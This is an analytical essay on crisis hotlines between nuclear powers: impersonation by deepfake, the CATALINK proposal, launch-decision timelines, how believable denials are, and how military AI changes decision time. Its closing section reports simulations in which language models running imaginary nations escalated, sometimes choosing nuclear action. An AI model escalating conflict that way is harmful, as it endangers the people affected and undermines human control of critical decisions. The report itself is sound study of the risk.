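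Duda's office put another hoax caller through to him on the night of 15 November 2022, after the missile landed in the Polish village. The caller posed as Macron, and Duda assured him that he was being extra careful and did not want a war with Russia. The hoaxer only wanted a recording, but a hostile government could have used such a call to give the president of a NATO country false intelligence about who had fired the missile.

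AI makes it easier to impersonate officials, including on video. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller pressed him on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin grew suspicious and ended the call. In mid-2025 an impostor posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, used a cloned voice and the messaging app Signal to contact three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. Neither attempt is known to have done much damage, but both reached their targets.

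A dedicated line is much harder to spoof, mainly because nobody has to recognise a voice. The terminals are in known places, and operators at each end exchange tests all day. Without the secret key, even someone with a perfect copy of Putin's voice cannot produce a message that the American terminal will decode. Text also has no face or tone of voice for a deepfake to copy. A private phone offers none of this protection, because anyone with the number can ring it.

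The encryption key proves that a message came from the other government's terminal, but not who sent it. McNamara had the same doubt about Kosygin in 1967. In practice the risk is small, because an impostor would have to get past the Kremlin's guards or be an insider.

A good line can also help against public fakes. In 2022 a fake video showed Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms, and in 2023 hijacked Russian broadcasts carried a fake Putin announcing general mobilisation. In a *Foreign Affairs* article summarised by the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, Erin Dumbacher worries that a fake could persuade the leader of a nuclear power that a first strike was coming, and notes that Donald Trump views deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. If a convincing video of that kind appeared, the supposed speaker could disown it most quickly with a message over an authenticated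 line.

### Repairs that need no new equipment

Walker and Wehsener think governments could most easily fix poor maintenance, lost skills, outdated equipment, the temptation to use more convenient devices and the lack of clear procedures. A government can do much of this alone, for example by training more operators than it needs and settling in advance who decides that an incident deserves a message, who writes it and who may send it. David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, told the Geneva participants that even the most robust military line fails if the person answering has no authority to speak.

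Drills cost little money, but they take up the time of senior people, who tend to send deputies. They work best when the other side takes part, so they are likely to stop the next time the two sides quarrel. There is also a small risk that someone will mistake a drill for a real attack. In January 2018 a worker at Hawaii's emergency agency did so and sent a ready-made warning of an incoming missile to phones across the state. A correction followed 38 minutes later.

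Agreed rules are cheaper still but much harder to get. In *Securing the Signal*, Steins proposes that a neutral group of states draft voluntary standards, including a promise to answer at any hour, a ban on escalatory messages and a shared way to verify identity. He concedes that mistrust would slow the work and that a rival might stall it on purpose. China has argued in a working paper that better communication should follow an improvement in security relations, which would delay any such rules. Steins blames the lack of rules for the clash with Wagner's fighters in Syria, but rules would have changed little while Moscow was disowning the men.

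His ban on escalatory messages is also questionable. Kosygin's threat of 10 June 1967 would have broken it, yet the threat gave Johnson true and important information about how Moscow saw the war. The promise to answer is better, provided the first answer can be a simple acknowledgment. "Received, reply within two hours" would do this without committing a government to a position. Such a message would have been useful to Pakistani officers on the morning of 10 May 2025.

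Preset messages spare both sides minutes of drafting and translation in a crisis and remove the risk of a mistranslated word. *Last Chance*, which came out of a 2019 workshop of nuclear and computing experts, suggests that governments agree on a stock of short texts, translate them in advance and give each a code, including a distress code to warn that an enemy may have got into the system. Steins suggests "No launch detected" as one such message. However, officials must negotiate every phrase beforehand, and real crises produce events the list doesn't cover. A ready-made message is also easy to send in error, as happened with Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018.

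### Keys, fingerprints and voices

A crisis line can verify a sender's identity with something the sender holds, such as a secret key, or with a biometric check. Steins proposes adding biometric checks to crisis devices to defeat deepfakes, and rates four methods. Iris scans are the most secure and the least open to misuse. Fingerprints are nearly as good and, like voiceprints, easy for different countries to adopt together. Face recognition falls in the middle on every measure. Voiceprints carry a high risk of misuse, and voices can now be cloned cheaply.

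Biometric checks have a weakness when used between enemies. If the check happens inside the sender's device, the other side has to trust a machine it cannot inspect. If it happens at the receiving end, each leader must give a rival government a copy of his iris or fingerprint, which he can never change if someone steals it. Biometric checks could also lock out a lawful successor on the day a president is killed. Steins acknowledges the problems of privacy and political resistance.

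Shared keys avoid most of this. Two governments exchange them in person and can replace them whenever they suspect a theft. This requires an occasional meeting and some care in guarding the keys. A sensible arrangement would let each state identify its own leader however it likes and use the shared key to prove to the other side which state is writing.

### CATALINK

CATALINK is the most ambitious proposal for hardening these channels. Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, suggested the idea at a workshop at Stanford in January 2019, arguing that hotlines were too complicated to be secure. The system would supplement existing hotlines and connect several leaders at once, which no current line between nuclear powers can do.

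CATALINK has three parts. The Puck is a small, rugged computer that only encrypts, sends and receives short messages. The Resilient Omni-Frequency Crisis Communications System (ROCCS) is the network that carries them. The Broker links the two and sends each message by the fastest secure path available. A leader types a text and picks one or more recipients, whose devices raise an alert when it arrives. The recipient confirms the sender's identity with a key the two sides exchanged in person, and a human translates the text, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Nautilus Institute estimates that it takes about ten minutes from switching on the Puck to reading the message, if someone is ready at the other end. In June 1967 Kosygin's messages typically took about 17 minutes to reach Johnson, so the gain in speed is modest for an ordinary crisis.

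The Puck's designers want rivals to trust it without having to trust each other. They would publish everything, from the software to the processor design. The proposed operating system core, seL4, has a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. Each state would build its own Pucks from the blueprint, using its own factories and suppliers, and could choose its own cipher. The two ends would share a secret key, as they did with the paper tapes of 1963. The design leaves out public-key encryption, which a future quantum computer might break.

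The network is the harder part. It would be a mesh of many relays that pass messages along and route around any that are destroyed. It would stay on permanently and carry a constant stream of encrypted traffic, so that an eavesdropper could not tell when a real message went through. *Last Chance* describes relays on ships and sea platforms as the most promising, because they face the fewest regulations and would be the hardest to wipe out. The network would have to cross oceans, possibly after a nuclear war, whereas the mesh networks that kept people connected in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina and in lower Manhattan after the attacks of 2001 each covered only part of a city. A later workshop suggested looking at satellites that relay messages among themselves.

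The 2020 report set out a timetable and rough costs.

| Period | Work | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | First working Puck | $10–12 million |
| Months 0–6 of the network | Design, simulation and a trial with fewer than 10 relays | $1–2 million |
| Months 6–12 | Radio links and a pilot with 100 relays | $7–10 million |
| Months 12–24 | Worldwide tests with 1,000 relays, then launch | $10 million |

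That comes to between $28 million and $34 million, which is very little compared with spending on nuclear forces. The total excludes the cost of running the network afterwards, which the planners intended to work out during the tests.

Progress has been much slower than planned. Grosse's code, *hotline*, published under the name n2vi, has exchanged a few messages, and he describes it as "a long way from a product" for real use. The European Leadership Network, a group of former officials and experts, has said that the project is past the conceptual stage and ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate. But in March 2026 the network still called it a blueprint, and its FAQ describes the prototype as unfinished. In the months before that, the activities listed on the Institute for Security and Technology's project page were mostly workshops, articles and a short film narrated by Rose Gottemoeller.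 *The CATALINK Brief*, which the institute published in May 2026, names two government backers, Switzerland and Germany, neither of which has nuclear weapons.

The brief says that most nuclear-armed states, and ideally all, would have to support the system for it to become a global hotline. Elsewhere the think tank argues that it would be useful even if only a few joined. Both can be right, since two states could use Pucks over the ordinary internet without waiting for the rest. That version would be cheap, and it would most obviously suit pairs with no line between their leaders, such as the United States and North Korea. The mesh needs far more agreement because its members would own and maintain it together, and Washington and Moscow never opened even the one joint warning centre they agreed on in 2000.

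CATALINK would help most against accidents and attacks, and it might still carry a message in a war that had disabled every other channel. It would help little when governments refuse to communicate, which has caused most of the known silences since 2022. A leader who will not take a telephone call can also ignore a message on a Puck. An open design might win over a government that stays off a line because it suspects the equipment, but Beijing's public objections have been about Taiwan and American patrols, which an open design would not address.

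## When a message arrives in time and is believed

A message can change a decision only if it reaches the person deciding while the decision is still open and that person believes it. A working line, trained operators at both ends and a leader willing to write do not guarantee either.

In October 1950 Washington received a Chinese warning in time but did not believe it. Zhou Enlai, China's premier, told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the old border between North and South. The message arrived days before the troops crossed, but American officials distrusted the ambassador and thought Beijing was bluffing. According to an article in War on the Rocks, they did not ask Beijing whether to take the warning seriously. Chinese troops entered Korea that month and by January had driven the Americans back south of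 the parallel.

### Thirty minutes

Leaders have the least time when they think missiles are already on their way. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch, and the generals on the emergency call may only advise (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A message therefore has to reach one person, who is probably already on that call. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out minute by minute what would happen if Russia fired intercontinental missiles at the United States. Blair, a former missile launch officer, campaigned against keeping missiles ready to fire on warning, but other published estimates are broadly similar.

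The table compares his sequence with the steps for sending Moscow a question that the president requests at the end of the briefing. The right-hand column is a rough estimate that allows four minutes to draft and approve two sentences, two for a linguist at the other end to translate them on sight, three to bring them to the leader, and five for the leader to find out from his commanders what has happened. The answer then takes as long to come back as the question took to arrive.

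| Minutes after launch | Warning and decision in the United States | A question to Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles' hot exhaust | |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are of an attack | |
| 4–9 | Staff alert the president and dial in the advisers they can reach | |
| 9–10 | The commander of US nuclear forces explains the threat and the options | The president asks for a message |
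| 10–17 | Ground radars pick up the missiles; the president deliberates | Staff send the message at 14; a linguist in Moscow translates it by 16 |
| 17–18 | The president gives the order and proves his identity with a code | |
| 18–22 | The Pentagon transmits the order; launch crews check it | The Russian leader reads the question at 19 and asks his commanders |
| 22–27 | Missiles leave their silos | Moscow drafts an answer |
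| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | Moscow sends the answer at 28; a linguist in Washington translates it by 30 |
| 33 | | The president reads the answer |

The answer arrives sixteen minutes too late. The 23-minute estimate for the exchange is, if anything, too low, since the quickest exchange on 10 June 1967 took 26 minutes.

Blair estimates that the president would have about seven minutes to decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which also published Lewis's figure, elsewhere estimates at most twelve. The estimates probably differ over how long it takes to check the warning and send the order, but even twelve minutes is only about half the time the exchange of messages needs. Blair's sequence also has no step at which anyone contacts Moscow.

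Washington could save time by asking earlier. If duty officers sent a ready-made question at minute 4, nobody would have to draft or translate anything. A ready-made answer such as "No launch detected", which Steins has proposed, might arrive before the president's briefing ended. But a Russian officer would need the knowledge and authority to answer for his country's forces, and neither government is known to have given its operators that authority.

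A state that has launched a missile by accident is better placed to send a warning in time, because it does not have to wait to be asked. If Russian officers noticed such a launch within five minutes, a warning could reach the president at about minute 14, three minutes before the deadline. The outcome depends on how quickly the side at fault admits the mistake. India took two days to admit that it had accidentally fired a missile in 2022.

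So far, sensors and human judgement have cleared up the false alarms. Senator Charles Percy, who was at NORAD headquarters in November 1979 when the screens showed a Soviet attack, recalled panic during six minutes that "seemed like hours to us", according to Chatham House's study of near nuclear use, *Too Close for Comfort* (2014). Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. In May 1967 a solar flare blinded American warning radars, and bomber crews prepared to take off because it looked like Soviet jamming. A bulletin from Air Force solar forecasters stopped them, as Ruhl (2023) recounts in *Call me, maybe?*, a review of the evidence on hotlines for the charity Founders Pledge. As far as historians know, nobody called the other side during either alarm, or during those of 1983 and 1995.

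### Shorter flights and longer wars

Other missiles leave even less time. A ballistic missile's flight time depends mainly on distance and can be estimated from the physics of its arc. On the most fuel-efficient path, it takes about 28 minutes to cover 8,000 kilometres, about 12 to cover 2,000, and six or seven to cover the roughly 700 kilometres between Islamabad and New Delhi. A flatter path is quicker. A submarine 2,000 kilometres from Washington could therefore destroy the city two or three minutes after the president's briefing ended. Cruise missiles are much slower, but Blair thinks that stealthy ones fired from submarines off the American coast would probably go undetected for their whole flight, so the president would have no warning.

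The deadline in the table applies only to American missiles in silos, which must launch before the incoming warheads arrive or may be lost. In Blair's sequence the submarines fire after the first Russian warheads have exploded, and they could wait much longer. Officials in Jimmy Carter's administration argued that a president "could decide to retaliate in a few minutes" but should not have to, according to documents the National Security Archive (2019) published. A president willing to lose the silo missiles would have hours, enough for several messages.

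Congress ordered a study of this choice, and Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, advised against giving up the option to launch quickly. They think an enemy is less likely to strike if he expects an immediate reply, and that the president needs the option in extreme circumstances. They would rather reduce the pressure to launch by making the forces and their communications harder to destroy, so that waiting is less risky. The disagreement is about which is more likely, an enemy tempted by a slow American response or a president misled by a false warning, and nobody has good data on either.

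Chambers and colleagues also distinguish decisions that a president must make within minutes from those that allow hours or a few days. The slower kind may well be more common. Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky (2022), in *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*, describe a growing consensus that a nuclear war would most likely grow out of a regional conventional war. Leaders in such a war could face five successive decisions: whether to make nuclear threats, whether to use a few nuclear weapons, how to answer a limited strike, whether to widen the attacks, and whether to launch an all-out attack. Leaders are likely to deliberate more when they have more time, but these decisions may come close together.

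| Situation | Time before a leader must decide | What fits |
|---|---|---|
| Planned missile test | A day or more | A notice sent beforehand |
| Test or accident between India and Pakistan | Six or seven minutes of flight | A notice beforehand; otherwise an explanation afterwards |
| Missile from a submarine near the coast | About 12 minutes of flight | A notice beforehand |
| Accidental launch of an intercontinental missile | About 17 minutes from launch | One unprompted message, if the sender is quick |
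| False alarm of an intercontinental attack | 8 to 13 minutes from the first alert | A ready-made question and answer between duty officers |
| Unexplained alert or movement of bombers | Hours | Several exchanges |
| One nuclear weapon used in a regional war | Hours or days | Several exchanges, including offers to stop |

Advance notices work best when there is the least time to react, and leaders' lines are more useful when there is more time. A treaty that requires officers to send launch notices therefore protects better against a false alarm of attack than an improved link between presidents does.

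### What a denial is worth

Suppose a question gets through and the other side answers, "We have launched nothing." Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much that answer should reassure the leader who reads it, once the possibilities have been assigned probabilities. The numbers here are invented for illustration, since nobody has data from which to estimate them.

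Imagine 1,000 warnings that look alike, of which 100 are real attacks, so that the chance of attack is 10% before anyone speaks. An innocent state sends a denial 90% of the time; in the remaining cases its leader is asleep, unsure or too slow. An attacker sends a denial half the time. The probability that a denial comes from an attacker is then

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.06.

| What the leader gets | Real attacks | False warnings | Chance of attack |
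|---|---|---|---|
| A denial | 50 | 810 | 6% |
| Silence on a working line | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Silence on a line known to be dead | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The denial helps a little. Silence on a working line is alarming, because an innocent state would usually have answered. If both sides know the line is dead, silence tells the leader nothing and his estimate returns to 10%. If he thinks there is an even chance that the line is dead, silence raises his estimate only to about 13%. Regular tests therefore make silence more informative. They also protect the innocent side from suspicion when a cable breaks, provided operators report the fault at once by another route.

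In this example, a working line also makes a patient leader more dangerous. Suppose he would fire only if he thought the chance of attack was above 30%. Without a line he holds fire all 1,000 times. With one he fires on the 140 occasions when he hears nothing, and 90 of those are false warnings. The line does help a jumpier leader, who would fire at anything above 8%. Without it he fires every time, and with it he holds back in 860 cases, 810 of which are false warnings.

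More reliable replies would remove most of this danger. If innocent states answered 99% of the time, the patient leader would get no reply in only nine false warnings instead of 90. Hourly tests cannot ensure that reliability, because it depends on whether someone with authority will reply within minutes at three in the morning.

Whether a message is believed also depends on how a government usually handles calls. If it ignores half its calls in quiet times and would also ignore half if it were attacking, the caller learns nothing from its silence or its denial. Beijing refuses calls as a way of showing displeasure, which may weaken its ability to reassure Washington when it needs to.

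A denial's effect also depends on what the leader believed beforehand. In a war, he might think the chance of attack was 50% when the warning came. A denial would then lower it only to 36%, which is still terrifying. Denials reassure leaders most in calm periods, when they need them least, which is one reason to doubt that a hotline can rescue two states that no longer trust each other.

### Talk that costs nothing

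The example assumes that half of all attackers send no denial. Some might prefer an ultimatum, and others might not have told the terminal's operators about the attack. But a careful attacker would have a denial ready. If attackers deny as often as innocent states do, the two terms in the formula shrink in the same proportion, and the chance of attack stays at 10% after a denial.

Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, because a liar can make them as easily as an honest person. In the standard model, published by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982, one person knows something and another decides what to do after hearing from the first. The closer their interests, the more precise and believable the statements can be. When their interests are too far apart, the listener does best to ignore what the speaker says.

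The theory explains why deconfliction lines can work between enemies. An officer in Syria who gave the other side a false altitude would have endangered his own pilots, so his statement was believable even though making it required no sacrifice. A denial of attack is harder to believe, because an attacker and an innocent state both want the listener to hold fire. The Russian answers about the fighters near the Syrian gas plant in 2018 had the same weakness, and they misled the Americans on the crucial point.

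Some messages can be checked, however. If a Russian leader wrote, "One missile launched by accident, it will fall in the Barents Sea, no others will follow," the Americans could compare all three statements with their own radar. An attacker's missiles would not match that message. If only 5% of attackers could pass such a check, and innocent states sent an accurate message 90% of the time, a message that passed would lower the estimated chance of attack from 10% to below 1%. In Blair's sequence the radars pick up the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, so the message would have to arrive by about then for anyone to compare it with the track before the president decided.

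A state can also make its message more believable by doing something an attacker would be reluctant to do, such as ordering bombers back to base or bringing submarines to the surface, although these steps take hours. Governments also stay fairly honest on routine matters because they fear that being caught in a lie would make others doubt them later. That fear does little to restrain a leader who has decided to start a nuclear war.

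Information can be more believable when the sender does not know he is sending it. During the Able Archer exercise of November 1983, East Germany had an agent inside NATO, Rainer Rupp. Chatham House cites evidence that he reported on 9 November that the exercise was not a cover for a nuclear strike. NATO could have sent the same assurance over an official line, but Moscow would have expected it to say so either way. (Historians do not know whether Rupp's report changed any minds in Moscow.)

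### Schelling's case for talking to the enemy

Thomas Schelling, the strategist who suggested a direct line in 1958, accepted that enemies lie to each other. He argued that they still need to communicate, because even the bitterest nuclear rivals share an interest in avoiding the worst outcome. Miller and Ruhl both build on his reasoning.

Schelling saw the line chiefly as a way to restore justified confidence in a crisis. Each side may be preparing to fire only because it thinks the other is about to. Neither wants war, and each would stop if it knew that the other would. This case is much closer to the two pilots than to the attacker's denial, since both sides gain if the message is true and both lose if it is false. Cheap talk can work between such states, but it is hard for them to know that they are in this situation.

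He also applied the argument to war. In a 1957 article he argued that enemies can settle on limits without speaking if one limit stands out from the rest. He called such limits focal points. In Korea both sides largely kept the ground war to the peninsula, whose northern border was an obvious place to stop. After the first nuclear explosion, the obvious limit would be gone, and nothing clearly separates two weapons from five or five from twenty. Leaders could still agree on an arbitrary limit, but they would have to tell each other what it was. James Schlesinger, US defence secretary in the 1970s, imagined describing to the Soviet leaders "precisely and meticulously the limited nature of our actions".

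The case for a hotline is strongest when both sides want to end a war. Each would fear being the only one to stop firing, so they would have to agree on a time to stop. Ashton Carter thought that leaders would communicate through "the violent actions they ordered" with or without a hotline. Ruhl replies that restraint is harder to express through actions than escalation. A pause in firing may mean that one side wants peace or that it is reloading.

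Schelling saw drawbacks too. He warned against "the mischievous influence of haste", and in 1984 he discussed ways in which governments might misuse a hotline. He also pointed out that being easy to reach is not always an advantage, because a leader who cannot receive a threat cannot give in to it, and an enemy who knows this has less reason to make one. Ruhl applies a similar argument to nuclear war: leaders who doubt that they could call off a fight may be more reluctant to start one. If so, a line certain to survive would slightly weaken deterrence. The argument is coherent but probably weaker than Schelling's main case, because leaders already have overwhelming reasons to fear nuclear war, and an accidental war would begin without anyone weighing those reasons.

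### Whether the lines have lowered the risk

Schelling gives good reasons to expect hotlines to help, but researchers have found it hard to show that they have. Officials praise hotlines. The US defence secretary Caspar Weinberger called the line to Moscow "invaluable in major crises" in 1983, but his department was proposing to upgrade it at the time.

Most of the academic evidence comes from the 1967 messages. Ruhl sorted them by purpose and classed 86% as crisis management (about 18 messages), 5% as threats (about one) and 10% as mixed or unclear (about two). These figures describe the senders' apparent aims, not the messages' effects, and one threat can outweigh many reassurances. Researchers who read the same messages disagree about the effect of the exchange on the morning of 10 June 1967. Ball thought it may have prevented a clash between the superpowers, while Miller thinks the hotline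 made the crisis worse at a critical moment.

Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon, who studied the 1967 exchange, later offered a theory of how the hotline might build trust. In their theory, a leader who uses it takes on the role of someone who trusts his rival and casts the rival in the same role, and each then tends to act that way. Ruhl objects that they give little evidence for this and appear to have chosen crises that ended in cooperation. Studying only those crises cannot show whether the hotline produced the cooperation, because it leaves out any in which leaders used the line and things went badly.

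The two scholars also object that the speed of hotlines "deprives decision-makers of information collected through slower channels". Miller adds that the line is designed to bypass most of the government and the military, at least for a time. The objection matters little when missiles are in the air, because no diplomat's report could arrive in time. It matters much more in crises that last hours or days, which are also the ones long enough for leaders to exchange messages. An immediate acknowledgement would give leaders time to hear from their diplomats and intelligence officers before they answer in full.

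Chatham House is more sceptical, concluding that hotlines work only if each side trusts the other to want the crisis resolved and to take the agreed steps, and that the evidence of past crises does not justify relying on that. It also cites the failed Soviet coup of August 1991, when the plotters cut off the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, from the outside world for three days and took his nuclear briefcase. He could not have used the hotline, and the people who could reach Moscow's end were not necessarily acting for him. Chatham House gives more credit for avoiding disaster to outside mediators and to the prudence of individuals such as Stanislav Petrov in 1983.

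A government can correct the other side's false belief only if it knows about it. During Able Archer, neither side is known to have used the hotline, and Washington had little reason to, because it did not yet understand how worried some Soviet officials were. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, told the West about those fears. Leaders may need this kind of intelligence before they know what their message should say.

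The evidence for the success stories is also weaker than it looks. On 28 December 1984 a Soviet missile went off course and crashed in Finland. By some accounts Moscow used the hotline to tell Washington that the launch was a mistake, as the line's inventors had hoped. Ruhl traced this claim to Ball's article and found that Ball had apparently relied on a British tabloid.

The main problem, which better records would not solve, is that historians cannot observe a war that was avoided or rerun October 1973 without a hotline. States on better terms tend both to set up hotlines and to settle their disputes peacefully, so the two can be correlated without one causing the other. Governments also declassify selectively. The spread of hotlines is weak evidence that they work, since a government may want one for prestige or because it looks like a cheap precaution. Ruhl concludes that he cannot be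 sure whether hotlines raise or lower the risk of escalation, though he thinks common sense suggests they lower it.

Ruhl nevertheless argues that a line able to survive a war could be worth a great deal. He uses made-up numbers to show how a tiny effect can matter when the stakes are enormous. He assumes that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, that one such war in five grows from a limited war killing a million people into one killing a billion, and that a line that could survive the war would prevent one in a thousand of those escalations. The line would then save about 2,000 lives a year on average. But if it instead caused one extra escalation for every thousand, about 2,000 more people would die each year on average, so the calculation cannot settle the question he leaves open.

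He therefore suggests war games designed as experiments, in which organisers would randomly assign players to teams with a working line or a failed one, put them all through the same nuclear crisis, and compare how often each group escalates. He estimates that a game with 100 to 200 players would cost $25,000 to $50,000, so the price of one large engineering project, about $10 million, would pay for 200 games. Players know that nobody will die, which limits what such games can show, but a large difference that appeared repeatedly would be better evidence than anything available now. The games could also vary how often the other side answers and how much the players trust it, the two factors behind the results in the Bayesian example.

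Another useful measurement, which needs no experiment, is how quickly the American notification centre translates routine messages and passes them to other agencies. Gottemoeller and Zhukov, who suggest it, admit that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented any escalation, and that the effect on risk depends on "who reads the messages and how they react". But the delays would at least show how many of a leader's few minutes are spent on translating and forwarding a message.

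## How AI changes the time for a decision

Software can now translate a short message in seconds, which would give a leader a few more minutes to decide. Similar software helps armed forces find targets and plan strikes faster, which leaves the other side less time to decide. AI can therefore lengthen or shorten decision time, depending on whose work gets faster, though people describe both effects as "speeding up" a crisis.

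### Where AI enters

The best-documented uses are in conventional war. The American Maven Smart System uses image recognition and other software to identify possible targets and pass them to officers. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, US Central Command reportedly used it heavily in the 2026 war against Iran. Senior commanders got information in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, but that advanced AI could finish in seconds some work that had once taken hours or even days (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). *Beyond Targeting* also describes an earlier demonstration in which 20 people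 using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. That figure measures labour saved, which an army can use to check targets more carefully or to find more of them.

Israel used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to propose targets in Gaza. According to early reports, Israeli officers had only seconds to review each of Lavender's suggestions. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected how much certainty its commanders chose to require. Ukraine's Delta system combines reports from battlefield sensors and offers recommendations. People approved the strikes in all these cases, and the software changed how many proposals reached them and how quickly.

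| Where AI enters | Speeds the user's own work | Shortens the other side's time |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting sensor data | Yes | Only if it guides a strike |
| Fusing intelligence from many sources | Yes | Only if it guides a strike |
| Proposing targets | Yes | Yes |
| Drafting options for a commander | Yes | Yes, if the commander acts sooner |
| Running drones | Yes, since a crew can manage more of them | Yes |
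| Running cyber operations | Yes | Yes, and the victim may not notice at first |

Drones have already brought this kind of warfare to nuclear forces. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases and destroyed or damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said the drones could use AI to continue on a planned route if they lost their signal. Crews on the ground had almost no warning. Three days later Putin told Trump by telephone that he would have to respond, and Russia did so with conventional weapons.

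There is much less public evidence of AI in nuclear command. General Anthony Cotton, who then led American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI should help his staff analyse information but must never make the decisions. In the launch sequence that Bruce Blair described, warning teams take about three minutes to assess satellite data, so even instant analysis by AI would save no more than that. AI may have more influence earlier in a crisis, when analysts judge whether a rival is dispersing its missiles and staff draft the options that they will later present to the president.

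### From faster strikes to trusted messages

The fear that AI makes a nuclear crisis more dangerous rests on a chain of claims. One side speeds up its operations with AI, and its rivals feel they must match its speed. All sides then have less time to check a warning, so a message from the other side matters more, provided the recipient already trusts the channel. The evidence is weaker for the later claims.

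The war against Iran is good evidence that military operations have become faster, but software has sped up the planning more than the fighting. Aircraft still have to reach their targets, and bombs still run out. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the war shows little about how a nuclear power would react to strikes at that pace.

There are signs that rival militaries want to keep up with each other in AI. Kahn and colleagues write that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI systems in their command structures, which shortens the time between spotting a target and firing at it. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. The Irregular Warfare Center cites a February 2026 analysis of AI in Chinese warship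 management. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand American work on drones and AI, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). Rivalry is a likely motive, though each military would probably buy software that saves labour even if its rivals did not.

A state can also respond to a faster enemy by making its forces harder to destroy. France and Britain keep missiles on submarines at sea, so they have little reason to decide faster even if an opponent can plan air strikes in minutes. The pressure to decide quickly is stronger on a state with few weapons in known places, such as Pakistan or North Korea, whose leaders may fear losing those weapons before they can decide what to do.

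AI doesn't make ballistic missiles fly faster, so the claim that it leaves everyone less time to check a warning is weak if it refers to missiles in flight. The time could still shrink indirectly if software became good enough to track mobile launchers or submarines, and the state that owns them decided to fire early or let junior commanders fire. Nobody has shown publicly that any state can track a rival's whole force this way.

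Conventional war is a more immediate route to the same danger. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives the illustration of an AI system that might produce fifty lawful targets a day, where human analysts once found a hundred in a year. Shereshevsky worries that armies will hold back less as the lists grow. A longer list also makes it more likely that a target lies beside a nuclear headquarters, as the Nur Khan air base did when India struck it in 2025, and staff working at that pace have less time to notice. If such a target were struck, the other side would have to judge within minutes whether the strike was aimed at its nuclear forces.

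The effect on messages depends on what they contain. The earlier example imagined 1,000 warnings, of which 100 were real attacks, and a simple denial lowered the estimated chance of attack from 10% to 6%. Now suppose that better software removes nine-tenths of the false warnings and misses no attacks. The leader sees 190 warnings instead of 1,000, which is a great improvement. But 100 of the 190 are real, so each one starts with a 53% chance of being an attack. If innocent states still send a denial 90% of the time and attackers half the time, the chance of attack after a denial is

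50 ÷ (50 + 81) ≈ 38%.

Better warning software gives leaders fewer alarms, but a denial from the other side does less to resolve each one. A message that the recipient can check remains much more effective. If only 5% of attackers could send a message that matched the radar data, receiving one would lower the estimated chance of attack from 53% to about 6%. Better warning software therefore gives states more reason to agree beforehand on such messages.

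### The case that AI gives leaders more time

AI may also warn leaders earlier. Software that searches satellite images every day might detect missile units leaving their bases long before a launch, giving governments days to ask for an explanation. King's College London's *Emerging technologies could risk catastrophic nuclear escalation* (2021) summarises a study that ranked faked media and satellite spoofing among the most dangerous new technologies, but found that AI could help stability by quickly turning large amounts of data into usable intelligence. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that, in a perfect world, software would handle the technical detail and leave people more time for the important choices.

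Whether AI gives leaders more time to decide depends on who gets the time it saves. In a bombing campaign, the commander can use that time for more strikes, as the Americans apparently did in Iran. During a missile warning, the missile's flight time sets the deadline, so any minute saved on checking the warning goes to the leader. The argument that AI gives leaders more time is therefore strongest for nuclear warning, where AI is least visible, and weakest for targeting, where armies already rely on it.

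No state has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train warning software on tests and simulations. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* points out that such systems are very sensitive to biased, incomplete or deliberately corrupted data, and that many give little insight into how they reached a result. Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm of 1983 partly because five missiles seemed too few for a real first strike. A system trained to recognise missiles would not necessarily take that into account.

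AI could also speed up the channel. In the earlier estimate, a question to Moscow and its answer took 23 minutes, including 12 for drafting and translation. If software cut those 12 minutes to zero, the answer to a question asked at minute 10 would arrive at minute 21, still about four minutes too late. Faster translation would help much more in a crisis lasting hours, as long as a linguist checked the result before anyone acted on it, because a fluent mistranslation doesn't look wrong.

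### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would run imaginary countries. In each simulation, copies of one model chose actions for eight nations over fourteen simulated days. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action, though peaceful actions were more common. A 2025 study of twelve newer models found much the same.

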